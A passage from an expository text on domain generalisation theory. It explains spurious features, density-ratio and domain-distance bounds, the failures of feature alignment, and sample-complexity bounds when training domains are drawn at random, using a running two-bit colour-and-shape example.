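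*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls the first kind of failure structural and the second *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The paper's example of a structural failure is a network that relied on surgical ink to diagnose skin lesions. Doctors had drawn marks around lesions they thought cancerous, perhaps using information that the photograph did not show. The marks therefore improved predictions on the training data, but they would be missing if the network were used before a doctor had examined the patient.

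The distinction affects how much a remedy raises the mixture risk. In the original example, replacing the colour rule with the shape rule raises it from 15% to 25%, an increase that no method for discarding the colour feature can avoid. In the variant with perfect colours, the same replacement does not raise the mixture risk.

To look for underspecification in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly with different random seeds. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

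They found similar variation in medicine. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in their random starting values for the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. They also built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, using data from a mostly British population. Some genetic variants are so strongly correlated that one can replace another, and each score used a different selection of them. The scores did about equally well on new British patients but varied widely on other patients. The rank correlation between the scores' performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

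On ImageNet, pixelation lowered the networks' accuracy by 56 points on average, while changing the seed typically changed the result by only two or three. Most of the drop was therefore common to all fifty copies, and differences in how they broke ties do not explain it. This does not prove that the drop was structural, because changing the seed explores only some of the tied predictors. If training breaks a tie the same way every time, all the copies fail alike even though an equally accurate and more robust predictor exists.

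### Why training uses colour even in easy tasks

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) gives reasons to expect such a bias. It studies deliberately easy tasks, in which the shape features determine the label in every domain and their distribution never changes. Colour is $+1$ or $-1$ in training and, given the label, is independent of shape. The classifier is linear, with a vector of shape weights and a single colour weight $w_{\text{col}}$, and it can classify perfectly with $w_{\text{col}} = 0$. The paper proves that training can still give weight to colour, in two ways.

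The first concerns the *max-margin classifier*, which has the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label. When a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the max-margin classifier in the long run, up to a rescaling of the weights. The majority are the examples whose colour agrees with the label, and the minority are the rest. Let $\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\rVert$ be the length of the weights needed to separate all the examples by shape alone, and $\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{min}}\rVert$ the length needed for the minority alone. On image data, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the required length grows with the number of examples, so a small minority needs much shorter weights.

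Suppose the lengths are 10 and 2. A colour weight of 1 gives every majority example the score it needs. It also gives every minority example a score of $-1$, so shape has to contribute 2 there, which takes shape weights of length 4. The whole weight vector then has length $\sqrt{4^2 + 1^2} \approx 4.1$, compared with 10 for shape alone, and the max-margin classifier uses colour. (This assumes that the shape weights for the minority put no majority example on the wrong side.) With $r = \lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{min}}\rVert / \lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\rVert$, their theorem states informally that

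$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{col}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If $r$ is 0.01, the colour weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the colour of a majority example then lowers its score by at least 1.6, enough to turn a score of 1 into a wrong answer. If $r$ is 1, the upper bound is zero and colour has no positive weight.

The second way depends on how long training lasts. Take a single shape bit that always equals the label, and a colour bit that equals it with probability $p$. The max-margin classifier for these data ignores colour, but gradient descent approaches it very slowly. At the start every example has the same influence, so the colour weight grows $2p-1$ times as fast as the shape weight. With the exponential loss, which is $e^{-s}$ for an example with score $s$, the colour weight settles where the majority and the minority pull equally hard:

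$$p\,e^{-w_{\text{col}}} = (1-p)\,e^{w_{\text{col}}}, \qquad w_{\text{col}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The shape weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically with the training time $t$, because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. The ratio of colour weight to shape weight therefore falls like $1/\ln t$, so halving it requires roughly squaring the training time. At $p = 85\%$, the ratio is about 13% at $t = 1{,}000$ and still 6.4% at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a rate of this form for all their easy tasks in which the first effect is absent.

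A small colour weight may do no harm. With these two bits, the classifier is still right when the colour is reversed, because the shape weight is larger. It fails only if colour becomes stronger than in training, or shape fainter. Ahuja and colleagues use almost the same example to show that more domains may not help, because every classifier whose shape weight exceeds the size of its colour weight is perfect in all training domains of this kind, even if there are infinitely many.

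Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave the same way by adding an artificial signal to images. The signal agreed with the label in half of the images, and they duplicated those images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change the max-margin classifier, so this test isolates the second effect. Networks trained with the duplicates relied more on the signal, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR10. The theorems cover only linear classifiers. In the easy tasks, these classifiers stop relying on colour when both effects are absent, but the researchers expect deep networks on harder tasks to fail in other ways too.

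### When pooled training is safe

Pooled ERM does carry a guarantee for a new domain if the training mixture covers that domain well enough. Let $p_T(x,y)$ and $p_{\text{mix}}(x,y)$ be the probabilities, or densities, of an input and label together. Suppose there is a number $B$ such that $p_T(x,y) \le B\,p_{\text{mix}}(x,y)$ for every pair. Since the loss is never negative,

$$R_T(h) = \sum_{x,y} \ell(h(x),y)\,p_T(x,y) \;\le\; B\sum_{x,y} \ell(h(x),y)\,p_{\text{mix}}(x,y) = B\,R_{\text{mix}}(h)$$

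In the original two-bit example, colour is misleading in 15% of the mixture and 90% of the test domain. Pairs with a misleading colour are six times as common in the test domain, the other pairs are rarer there, and shape behaves the same in both, so $B$ is 6. For the colour rule, the bound is $6 \times 15\% = 90\%$, which equals its test risk because the rule makes errors only where the ratio is six. For the shape rule, the bound is a useless 150%, while the test risk is 25%. The bound depends on the predictor only through its mixture risk, so we cannot use it to tell that the shape rule is more robust.

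The earlier bound for a single training domain is a special case, because no pair can be more than $1/w_i$ times as common in domain $i$ as in the mixture. The same inequality applies when the proportions of the training domains change. If a hospital's share of the slides rises from 2% in training to 10% in use, and no other share grows by a larger factor, $B$ is at most 5.

If the mixture risk is zero, the test risk is zero too, for any finite $B$. Suppose we remove the label noise from the original example, so that shape always matches the label, and leave colour's behaviour unchanged. The shape rule then makes no errors on the mixture, and every other rule has a mixture risk of at least 7.5%. With enough data, pooled ERM selects the shape rule, which is also perfect in the test domain, even though colour is as misleading there as before.

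The probability that a rule with mixture risk $\varepsilon$ makes no errors on $n$ independent examples is at most $e^{-n\varepsilon}$. With sixteen rules and 20,000 examples, we can be 95% confident that any rule with no training errors has a mixture risk of at most about 0.03%. If $B = 6$, its test risk is at most about 0.17%.

Some label noise is harmless if each input has the same label probabilities in every domain. Choosing the less likely label for an input then adds the same expected error in every domain. A predictor's excess risk, the amount by which its risk exceeds the lowest possible, is therefore at most $B$ times as large on the test domain as on the mixture, where $B$ now needs to bound only the ratio of input probabilities. If the class contains the best predictor, the risk of pooled ERM approaches the lowest possible risk on both the mixture and the test domain.

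The original example violates this condition. When shape and colour conflict, colour gives the correct label 65% of the time on the mixture and 3.6% of the time in the test domain. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that the condition often holds when people label images, because annotators judge the same picture in much the same way wherever it comes from. They are less hopeful about labels from other sources, such as a biopsy result paired with an X-ray.

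Coverage is harder to ensure than stable labels. If a new scanner adds a slight tint that no training scanner produced, its images have probability zero under the mixture and $B$ is infinite. The bound then guarantees nothing, although a network that ignores the tint would still work. Some theories therefore require coverage only of the features that matter. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025), for example, assumes that the training domains together contain every value of the causal factors behind the label.

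Even when $B$ is finite, it can be very large. Suppose inputs have 100 independent yes-or-no features, each present in 50% of training inputs and 55% of test inputs. An input with all 100 features is then $1.1^{100}$ times as common in the test domain, so $B$ is about 14,000. With a mixture risk of just 0.01%, the bound on test risk would be above 100%.

A developer also usually cannot check the value of $B$, because in domain generalisation there are no data from the new domain to compare with the mixture. Unlabelled inputs from the new domain would give information about the ratio of input probabilities but not about the labels. Even the input ratio can take prohibitively large samples to estimate usefully, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020).

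A small known ratio is not always enough either. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) studies cases where no input is more than about twice as common in the new domain as in the old one, and a small class contains a perfect predictor for the new domain. The number of examples needed still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This does not contradict the safe case above, which requires a predictor with no errors on the training mixture. Here, the predictor that is perfect in the new domain may make many errors on the training data, so pooled ERM may reject it.

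## Bounds that add a distance between domains

The density-ratio bound guarantees nothing if a new scanner adds even a faint tint to its images. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) replaces the ratio with a distance that counts only differences the predictors in the class can detect. Its main theorem covers domain adaptation from a labelled source domain $S$ to a target domain $T$. For pooled training, $S$ is the training mixture.

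### The bound and its proof

Let $\mathrm{dis}_D(h, h')$ be the probability that two predictors give different labels to an input from domain $D$. The distance between $S$ and $T$ is the largest amount by which this probability can differ between them, over all pairs of predictors in the class:

$$d(S,T) = \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big|\mathrm{dis}_S(h,h') - \mathrm{dis}_T(h,h')\big|$$

(The published definition is twice this, and the published bound then halves it.)

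This distance can be small even when the density ratio is very large. In the earlier case of 100 yes-or-no features, whose frequencies rose from 50% to 55%, the ratio was about 14,000. Suppose each predictor in the class either uses a single feature or always gives the same answer. The rate at which any two predictors disagree then changes by at most 5 percentage points, so the distance is 5%.

The bound also involves the predictor $h^*$ in the class with the lowest total error on the two domains. That total is the *joint error*:

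$$\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big[R_S(h) + R_T(h)\big] = R_S(h^*) + R_T(h^*)$$

The proof bounds the target risk of any predictor $h$ by comparing it with $h^*$. If $h$ is wrong about a target input, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$R_T(h) \le R_T(h^*) + \mathrm{dis}_T(h,h^*)$$

By the definition of the distance, the disagreement rate in the target domain is at most $d(S,T)$ above the rate in the source domain:

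$$\mathrm{dis}_T(h,h^*) \le \mathrm{dis}_S(h,h^*) + d(S,T)$$

Whenever the two predictors disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong about it:

$$\mathrm{dis}_S(h,h^*) \le R_S(h) + R_S(h^*)$$

Putting these together gives

$$R_T(h) \;\le\; R_S(h) + d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The inequality holds for every predictor in the class at once, so it covers whichever one pooled ERM picks. Uniform convergence then lets us replace the source risk with the training error plus a small deviation.

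Enlarging the class can reduce the joint error but increase the distance between domains. If the class contains only the two constant predictors, the distance between any two domains is zero, but the joint error is large on most tasks. If it contains every function, the joint error is as low as possible, but the distance reflects every difference between the two input distributions, including the tint.

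### The bound on the sixteen rules

In the two-bit example, the class contains all sixteen rules, so two rules can disagree on any set of inputs. The two inputs where shape and colour agree form the set whose probability changes most, from 67.5% in the training mixture to 30% in the test domain, so the distance is 37.5%. The shape rule has the lowest total error, with 25% in the training mixture and 25% in the test domain, so the joint error is 50%.

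For the colour rule, the bound is 15% + 37.5% + 50% = 102.5%. For the shape rule, it is 25% + 37.5% + 50% = 112.5%. Both values are above 100%, so they guarantee nothing, and the rule with the lower bound is the one that fails. Following the proof step by step shows where the slack comes from:

| | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| True test error | 90% | 25% |
| After comparing with $h^*$ on the target | 95% | 25% |
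| After moving the disagreement to the source | 95% | 62.5% |
| After replacing disagreement with source errors | 102.5% | 112.5% |

The steps are nearly tight for the colour rule but not for the shape rule, which is $h^*$ itself. Its disagreement with $h^*$ is zero in every domain, but the bound still includes the full distance and adds the rule's source error twice.

The distance and the joint error are the same for every predictor in the class, so the bound always ranks predictors by source risk alone. Choosing the predictor with the lowest bound is therefore the same as pooled ERM. The bound can indicate how much to trust a class of predictors in a new domain, but it gives no basis beyond source risk for choosing among them.

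### Which terms the data reveal

Estimating the source risk requires only labelled training data. Estimating the distance also requires unlabelled inputs from the target domain. In the simplest version, a developer trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best such classifier is wrong on a share $a$ of source inputs and a share $b$ of target inputs, the distance is $1 - a - b$. In the two-bit example, the best classifier predicts "training" when the bits agree and "test" when they conflict. It is wrong on 32.5% of the mixture and 30% of the test domain, so the distance is again 37.5%. For richer classes, finding the best classifier is computationally intractable. A worse classifier underestimates the distance, so the resulting bound may be invalid.

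The joint error depends on target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. They leave it out of their own experiments, which classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, reasoning that a single classifier that relies on positive and negative words should work for every kind of product. With clothing reviews as the target, sources at a greater estimated distance gave higher errors. For books and DVDs, though, the distance term alone was well above 50%, so the bound was useful for comparing sources but not for estimating the error itself.

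The theory also gives a rough idea of when source data stop helping someone who has some target labels. More source data cannot remove the bias due to the distance and the joint error, but the uncertainty from a target sample of size $m_T$ shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{d/m_T}$, where $d$ is now the VC dimension. With $d = 1{,}601$ and a bias of 0.715, values close to those in the review experiments, the bias and the uncertainty are equal at about 3,130 target examples. Beyond that number, the weighting that minimises the bound gives the source data no weight, however plentiful they are.

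In domain generalisation, the developer has no target inputs either, so only the source risk is left to estimate.

### Unseen domains near a mixture of the training domains

Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, try to recover some of the missing information from differences among the training domains. They consider the *convex hull* of those domains, which is the set of all mixtures one can form from them with any weights. If no two training domains are more than $\epsilon$ apart, then no two mixtures are either. For any set of inputs $A$ and two mixtures with weights $\pi_i$ and $\pi'_k$,

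$$\sum_i \pi_i D_i(A) - \sum_k \pi'_k D_k(A) = \sum_{i,k} \pi_i \pi'_k \big[D_i(A) - D_k(A)\big] \le \epsilon$$

because an average of differences cannot exceed the largest one.

Now let $U$ be an unseen domain, let $\gamma$ be its distance from the closest mixture in the hull, and let $\pi_i$ be the weights of that mixture. The resulting bound is

$$R_U(h) \;\le\; \sum_{i} \pi_i R_{D_i}(h) + \epsilon + \gamma + \text{label mismatch}$$

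The label mismatch replaces the joint error. It is the average difference between an input's label probabilities in the mixture and in the unseen domain. It is zero if each input has the same label probabilities in every domain.

Training data reveal the risks $R_{D_i}(h)$ and $\epsilon$. They do not reveal $\gamma$, the mismatch or the weights. In the two-bit example, shape and colour agree on 70% of inputs in training domain 1, 65% in training domain 2 and 30% in the test domain. The closest mixture is therefore domain 2 on its own, with $\gamma = 35\%$, while $\epsilon$ is only 5%. For the colour rule, the bound is

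$$20\% + 5\% + 35\% + 57.7\% = 117.7\%$$

The training data account for 25 of these 117.7 points.

Albuquerque and colleagues build a training method on this result. They train a network to learn features that are useful for the task but make it hard for a set of domain classifiers to tell the training domains apart, which lowers $\epsilon$. The theorem only weakly supports lowering $\epsilon$. If the unseen domain is an exact mixture of the training domains and labels depend on inputs in the same way in every domain, its risk is exactly the weighted average of the training risks, so the $\epsilon$ term only loosens the bound. Lowering $\epsilon$ also need not lower $\gamma$ when the unseen domain lies outside the hull.

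They suggest that removing clues to the training domains from the features may also remove clues to new ones, and some of their measurements support this. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, their method reduced the estimated distance between the unseen domain and the training domains in most cases. When the task was to recognise emotional states from brain recordings, with each person as a domain, the method's accuracy on new people was 55.8%, compared with 52.0% for pooled ERM. So aligning the training domains can help, but the benefit comes from how the network processes real data, which the theorem does not explain.

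Newer bounds use other distances but have the same gap. Yeom and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one must move probability mass to turn one distribution into the other. They split the difference between domains into a change in class frequencies and a change in the features of each class. The change in class frequencies matters only in proportion to the model's error on each class. This refinement is useful, but the feature distance to an unseen domain remains unknown. To relate that distance to a quantity that training can reduce, they bound it by the sum of an alignment loss, a measure of scatter, and the diameter of the feature space. A Wasserstein distance can never exceed that diameter, so the inequality would hold however poor the alignment was, and it does not show that a lower alignment loss brings new domains closer.

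Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, gives a bound that uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which depends on how far each of two distributions is from their average. Most of the bound shrinks as the number of domains and examples grows, but the distance between the training and target domains does not. Zheng writes that nothing can be done about this term without access to the target. In the two-bit example, the part of the bound that compares the training domains with the test domain is about 160% alone.

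### Making domains look alike can backfire

Many methods for domain adaptation try to minimise the two terms of the original bound that they can estimate, by learning features on which the source risk is low and the two domains are hard to tell apart. The joint error then also depends on the features, but these methods cannot measure how it changes.

The two-bit example shows how this goes wrong. The colour bit on its own is positive half the time in every domain, and so is the shape bit. A network that keeps only colour has therefore aligned all the domains perfectly, including the test domain, and so has a network that keeps only shape:

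| Features kept | Source risk | Distance | Joint error | Bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits, colour rule | 15% | 37.5% | 50% | 102.5% | 90% |
| Colour only, colour rule | 15% | 0% | 95% | 110% | 90% |
| Shape only, shape rule | 25% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 25% |

Keeping only shape gives a bound below 100% and the right ranking. But an algorithm that minimises the sum of source risk and distance selects colour, at 15%, over shape, at 25%. Dropping the shape bit removed the distance but raised the joint error, which this sum leaves out, from 50% to 95%.

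*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which aligning two domains makes it impossible to predict well in both. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 below it. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above it. A rule that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere is perfect in both domains, so the joint error is zero. Shifting the source inputs up by 1 and the target inputs down by 1 aligns them perfectly, since both are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, but each point now has opposite labels in the two domains. Any predictor's source and target error rates on the shifted inputs therefore add up to 100%, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

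Differences in label frequency between domains cause errors even without such a reversal. Suppose 50% of the slides at one hospital and 10% at another are cancerous, and the learned features have the same distribution at both. Any predictor that uses only these features flags the same share of slides at each hospital. If it flags half, at least 40% of its answers at the second hospital are wrong. If it flags fewer, it misses cancers at the first. Whatever share it flags, the two error rates add up to at least 40%.

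Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that also covers partial alignment. With $Y$ for the labels and $Z$ for the features,

$$R_S(h) + R_T(h) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\Big)^2$$

where $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance and its value for the labels is at least as large as for the features. For the two hospitals with perfect alignment it gives only 7.3%, so it is far from tight, but it applies to every algorithm that makes its predictions from such features. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) goes as far as to call methods that align features and minimise source error "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ.

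In experiments on three collections of digits whose label frequencies differ, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to align a labelled collection with an unlabelled one. Accuracy on the unlabelled collection rose in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the labelled one kept rising. The decline fits the theory, although the experiments do not separate the effect of label frequencies from other effects of long training. The initial rise suggests that moderate alignment helped.

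### No algorithm can do without both assumptions

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David and colleagues prove that no algorithm can succeed in general with only one of the two conditions, a small distance or a small joint error, even if it has unlabelled target inputs. This remains true under *covariate shift*, where each input has the same label probabilities in both domains.

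Their simplest example uses threshold rules, which answer 1 below some point on a line and 0 from that point on. It has 100 target points and 100 source points, placed alternately along the line. The target points have label 1 and the source points label 0. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both domains. Two threshold rules disagree on an interval, and an interval can contain at most one more point from one domain than from the other, so the distance is 1%. Each domain has a threshold rule that makes no errors there. But the joint error is 99%, and any threshold rule that makes no errors on the source is wrong on at least 99% of the target.

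When the joint error is small but the distance between domains is large, the two-worlds argument applies, because many predictors may fit the source perfectly yet make different predictions on the target.

Covariate shift is a weak assumption when the space of possible inputs is very large, as with photographs. The same input then almost never occurs in both samples, so almost any pattern of labels in the two samples is compatible with the assumption. A learner also needs some link between the labels of *similar* inputs. A small joint error provides one, because it means that a single predictor from a limited class works well in both domains.

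These worst-case results show that the terms of the bound cannot be removed without other assumptions, but they do not establish whether the terms predict which trained networks will do well on real data.

### A test on 12,000 networks

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, tested this by training about 12,000 image classifiers with pooled ERM. They used rotated handwritten digits, with each angle as a domain; VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs; and PACS. For every combination of training domains, they drew 100 random settings of the learning rate, batch size and other options. They computed the terms of the bound on half the data from each test domain and measured the test error on the other half.

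The bounds were loose mainly because the distances were large. The joint error was mostly small, so one classifier using the networks' features could have worked in both the training and test domains. The networks often did well in new domains even though a classifier could easily tell those domains from the training data. This can happen when the domains differ in ways that don't matter to the task. For example, two clouds of points can lie far apart along a line that separates the labels correctly in both.

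The researchers then compared how each quantity ranked the networks with how test error ranked them, using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The distance had three versions, one based on single predictors and two on disagreements between pairs:

| Quantity | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|
| Source error on held-out data | 0.712 |
| Source error + distance + joint error | 0.215 to 0.509 |
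| Source error + distance | 0.027 to 0.152 |

The full sum predicts much less well than the source error alone, even though it includes the joint error, which uses test labels. Without the joint error, the correlation almost disappears. Adding the distance to the source error therefore makes the prediction worse, presumably because the distance varies widely between networks in ways that have little to do with their errors.

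Vedantam and colleagues also tried measures that no theorem connects to the error in a new domain. One is *predictive entropy*, the network's average uncertainty about its answers. Another uses *Fisher information*, which describes how sensitive the outputs are to small changes in the weights. It compares the most sensitive directions on training inputs with those on test inputs. *Maximum mean discrepancy* is the distance between two domains' average features, computed after a transformation that lets the averages reflect more than the means of the original features. The *Jacobian norm* measures how much the outputs change when the input changes slightly.

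| Measure | Correlation alone | With source error, same weights everywhere | With source error, weights fitted to each set of training domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy on test inputs | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| Fisher information | 0.441 | 0.092 | 0.727 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.834 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.283 | 0.560 | 0.829 |
| Distance between domains (one version) | 0.154 | 0.336 | 0.772 |

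Used alone, all four measures predicted test error better than the distance did, but only entropy did better than the source error. Its advantage came from the digits, where it reached 0.853 against 0.744 for the source error. On VLCS and PACS, the source error was the better predictor. The Jacobian norm's correlation with test error was 0.83 on the digits and about zero on the other two data sets.

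The results in the last column are less impressive than they look, because fitting separate weights for each set of training domains requires the test errors of many networks, and a developer preparing for an unseen hospital has none. With the same weights everywhere, entropy and the Jacobian norm improved on the source error's 0.712, as did a simpler version of maximum mean discrepancy at 0.733, while Fisher information made the prediction much worse. Computing entropy on test inputs also requires images from the new domain, so a hospital could use it as a warning after its first slides arrive, but not to choose the network beforehand.

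The study covers three image benchmarks and a few network designs, so the exact correlations may not carry over to other data. Still, the distance was large for networks that did well in new domains, so the theory cannot explain their success, which must have had a cause other than similarity between the training and test inputs.

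## Guarantees when domains are drawn at random

The bounds in the last section include the distance to the new domain, which we cannot determine from the training data. Much of the theory of domain generalisation avoids this term by assuming, as Blanchard and colleagues did, that the training domains and the new domain are all drawn independently from the same meta-distribution $Q$. This assumption does not limit how much the domains can differ.

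### Domains in the role of examples

Fix a predictor $h$. Its risk on a random domain is a random number between 0 and 1, and the mean of that number is the average risk $R_Q(h) = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim Q}[R_D(h)]$. If every training domain supplies unlimited data, $m$ domains give $m$ independent draws of this number. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to domains as it did to single examples:

$$\Pr\left[\,\Big|\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_{D_i}(h) - R_Q(h)\Big| \ge \varepsilon\right] \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

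At 95% confidence, this allows the following deviations:

| Random training domains | Deviation in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 3 | 78 |
| 5 | 61 |
| 50 | 19 |
| 323 | 7.6 |
| 740 | 5 |

Most benchmarks are at the top of this table. DomainBed, the collection of data sets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assembled to compare methods, has three to six domains per data set, so holding one out for testing leaves two to five for training.

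Hoeffding's inequality must hold even for a predictor that is perfect in some domains and always wrong in others. If the risk varied by only a few points between domains, five domains would give a good estimate of the average risk. But five domains are too few to establish that the variation is small, because a kind of domain that makes up 20% of $Q$ is missing from five random draws about a third of the time.

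In the two-bit example, suppose $Q$ produces the test domain with probability 20% and each of the two training domains with probability 40%. The average risk is then 30% for the colour rule and 25% for the shape rule. With two random training domains and unlimited data from each, pooled ERM picks the colour rule 64% of the time, which is the chance that neither domain has misleading colours. This falls to about 36% with ten domains and about 5% with a hundred, so pooling works here given enough domains.

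Since ERM chooses its rule after seeing the domains, the deviation must again be small for every rule in the class at once. With a union bound, the number of domains needed to keep the deviation within 5 points rises from 740 for one fixed rule to about 1,300 for sixteen rules and about 3,500 for a million.

### The two-level bound

With limited data per domain, there are two sources of error. Let each of the $m$ domains supply $k$ examples. The gap between the average risk and the pooled training error $\hat{R}(h)$ splits into

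$$R_Q(h) - \hat{R}(h) = \Big[R_Q(h) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_i R_{D_i}(h)\Big] + \Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_i R_{D_i}(h) - \hat{R}(h)\Big]$$

The second bracket is the one that ordinary uniform convergence controls. For the first, the proof repeats the ghost-sample argument with $m$ imaginary extra domains. In the 2024 revision of their paper, Gouk and colleagues obtain

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big(R_Q(h) - \hat{R}(h)\big)\Big] \le 2\,\mathfrak{R}_{mk} + 2\,\mathfrak{R}_{Q,m}$$

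Both terms are Rademacher complexities, here applied to losses. For $\mathfrak{R}_{mk}$, we toss a coin for every example. For $\mathfrak{R}_{Q,m}$, we toss one coin per domain and ask how well the class can match the tosses with its risks on whole domains:

$$\mathfrak{R}_{Q,m} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sigma_i R_{D_i}(h)\Big]$$

For typical classes the sum shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{mk} + 1/\sqrt{m}$. The same expression bounds the expected excess risk of pooled ERM, the amount by which its average risk exceeds the lowest average risk in the class. Pooled ERM is therefore consistent for the average risk as the number of domains grows.

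The second term does not depend on $k$. If both terms have the same constant, going from one example per domain to infinitely many only halves the sum. Quadrupling the number of domains also halves it. By this bound, a developer who can get 5,000 slides diagnosed does better with 100 slides from each of 50 hospitals than with 1,000 from each of five.

A bound that holds with high probability appears in the first version of the same paper, by Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, every predictor in the class satisfies

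$$R_Q(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + 2\,\mathfrak{R}_{mk} + 2\,\mathfrak{R}_{m} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mk}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $\mathfrak{R}_m$ is the complexity on a sample with one example from each domain. The constants are generous. For a single predictor with unlimited data per domain, the bound needs about 7,900 domains to reach 5 points at 95% confidence, more than ten times as many as Hoeffding's inequality.

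The 2024 version also has a high-probability bound, but its only confidence term is $5\sqrt{\ln(3/\delta)/(2mk)}$, which shrinks with the total number of examples. This cannot be right, because both complexity terms are zero for one fixed predictor, so unlimited data from a single hospital would be enough to bound the average risk over all hospitals by the risk at that one. In the example above, a single random domain is training domain 1 in 40% of cases. In those cases, the bound would imply that the colour rule's average risk is at most 10%, but it is 30%. The error is in a step of the proof that bounds the average gap between the sampled domains and $Q$ but leaves out how much this gap varies between draws of domains. The bound on the expectation does not use that step and still holds.

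Because of the extra complexity term, a class rich enough to do well on known domains may be too rich for new ones. Li and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on image features from a fixed, pre-trained network, using a single setting to control complexity. On all six data sets, the classifiers that were most accurate on new domains were simpler than those that were most accurate on known domains.

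They also compared two ways to choose the setting without access to the test domain: holding out random images from the training domains, and holding out one whole training domain at a time. Under the lottery assumption, only the second gives an unbiased estimate of the risk on a new domain. With the larger of two feature networks, holding out whole domains instead of random images raised accuracy from 38.8% to 45.4% on camera-trap photographs and from 70.6% to 74.3% on PACS. On three other data sets, accuracy differed by at most half a point between the two methods.

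### Whether another method could need fewer domains

Gouk and colleagues prove that no method, even one that uses the domain labels, can in general learn faster than pooled ERM's rate of $1/\sqrt{mk} + 1/\sqrt{m}$. This holds even if each input has the same label probabilities in every domain. The rate is for the *minimax excess risk*, the excess risk of the best possible algorithm on the problem that is hardest for it.

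The proof combines two extreme kinds of problem. In one, $Q$ contains a single domain, so all $mk$ examples come from the same distribution and the task is ordinary learning. In the other, each domain consists of one input with its label, so the $k$ examples from a domain are identical and the learner has only $m$ distinct examples. Domain labels don't help in either case, so known lower bounds for ordinary learning apply, with $mk$ examples in the first and $m$ in the second.

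This result concerns only the hardest problems, and hospitals are nothing like domains with one slide each. There is also a gap between the bounds. If complexity is exactly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, the upper bound for ERM is about ten times the lower bound. The number of domains needed grows with the square of that factor, so the bounds do not rule out a method that needs only about a hundredth as many domains as ERM.

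A restriction on how domains differ can also reduce the number of training domains needed. If the risks of each predictor in the class differ by at most $s$ between any two domains, the change of domain adds at most $s$ to the bound on ERM's excess risk, however few the training domains. Gouk and colleagues demonstrate this with handwritten digits placed on a larger canvas, where each of the 1,369 possible positions is a domain. With the same total number of images, a convolutional network designed to be insensitive to position needed very few training positions, while a plain network needed many more. When the digits in some domains were also rotated, the convolutional network needed more training domains as rotations became more frequent. The guarantee requires the whole class to be insensitive to the change of domain, and the class must be fixed before training, so a developer cannot obtain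 the guarantee by using the training domains to search for an insensitive predictor.

The relation between inputs and labels may itself change between domains, and Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove a lower bound for that case. In essence, their hard problem has $N$ possible inputs, and in each domain a biased coin decides the label of each input. A learner with unlimited data from a domain knows how every coin fell there, but that is still only one toss per input. To find out which label is more common across domains, the learner needs many domains. If the two sides of the coin have probabilities at least $\beta$ apart, the excess risk of any algorithm in the worst case is at least

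$$c\,\min\left(\frac{N-1}{m\beta},\ \sqrt{\frac{N-1}{m}}\right)$$

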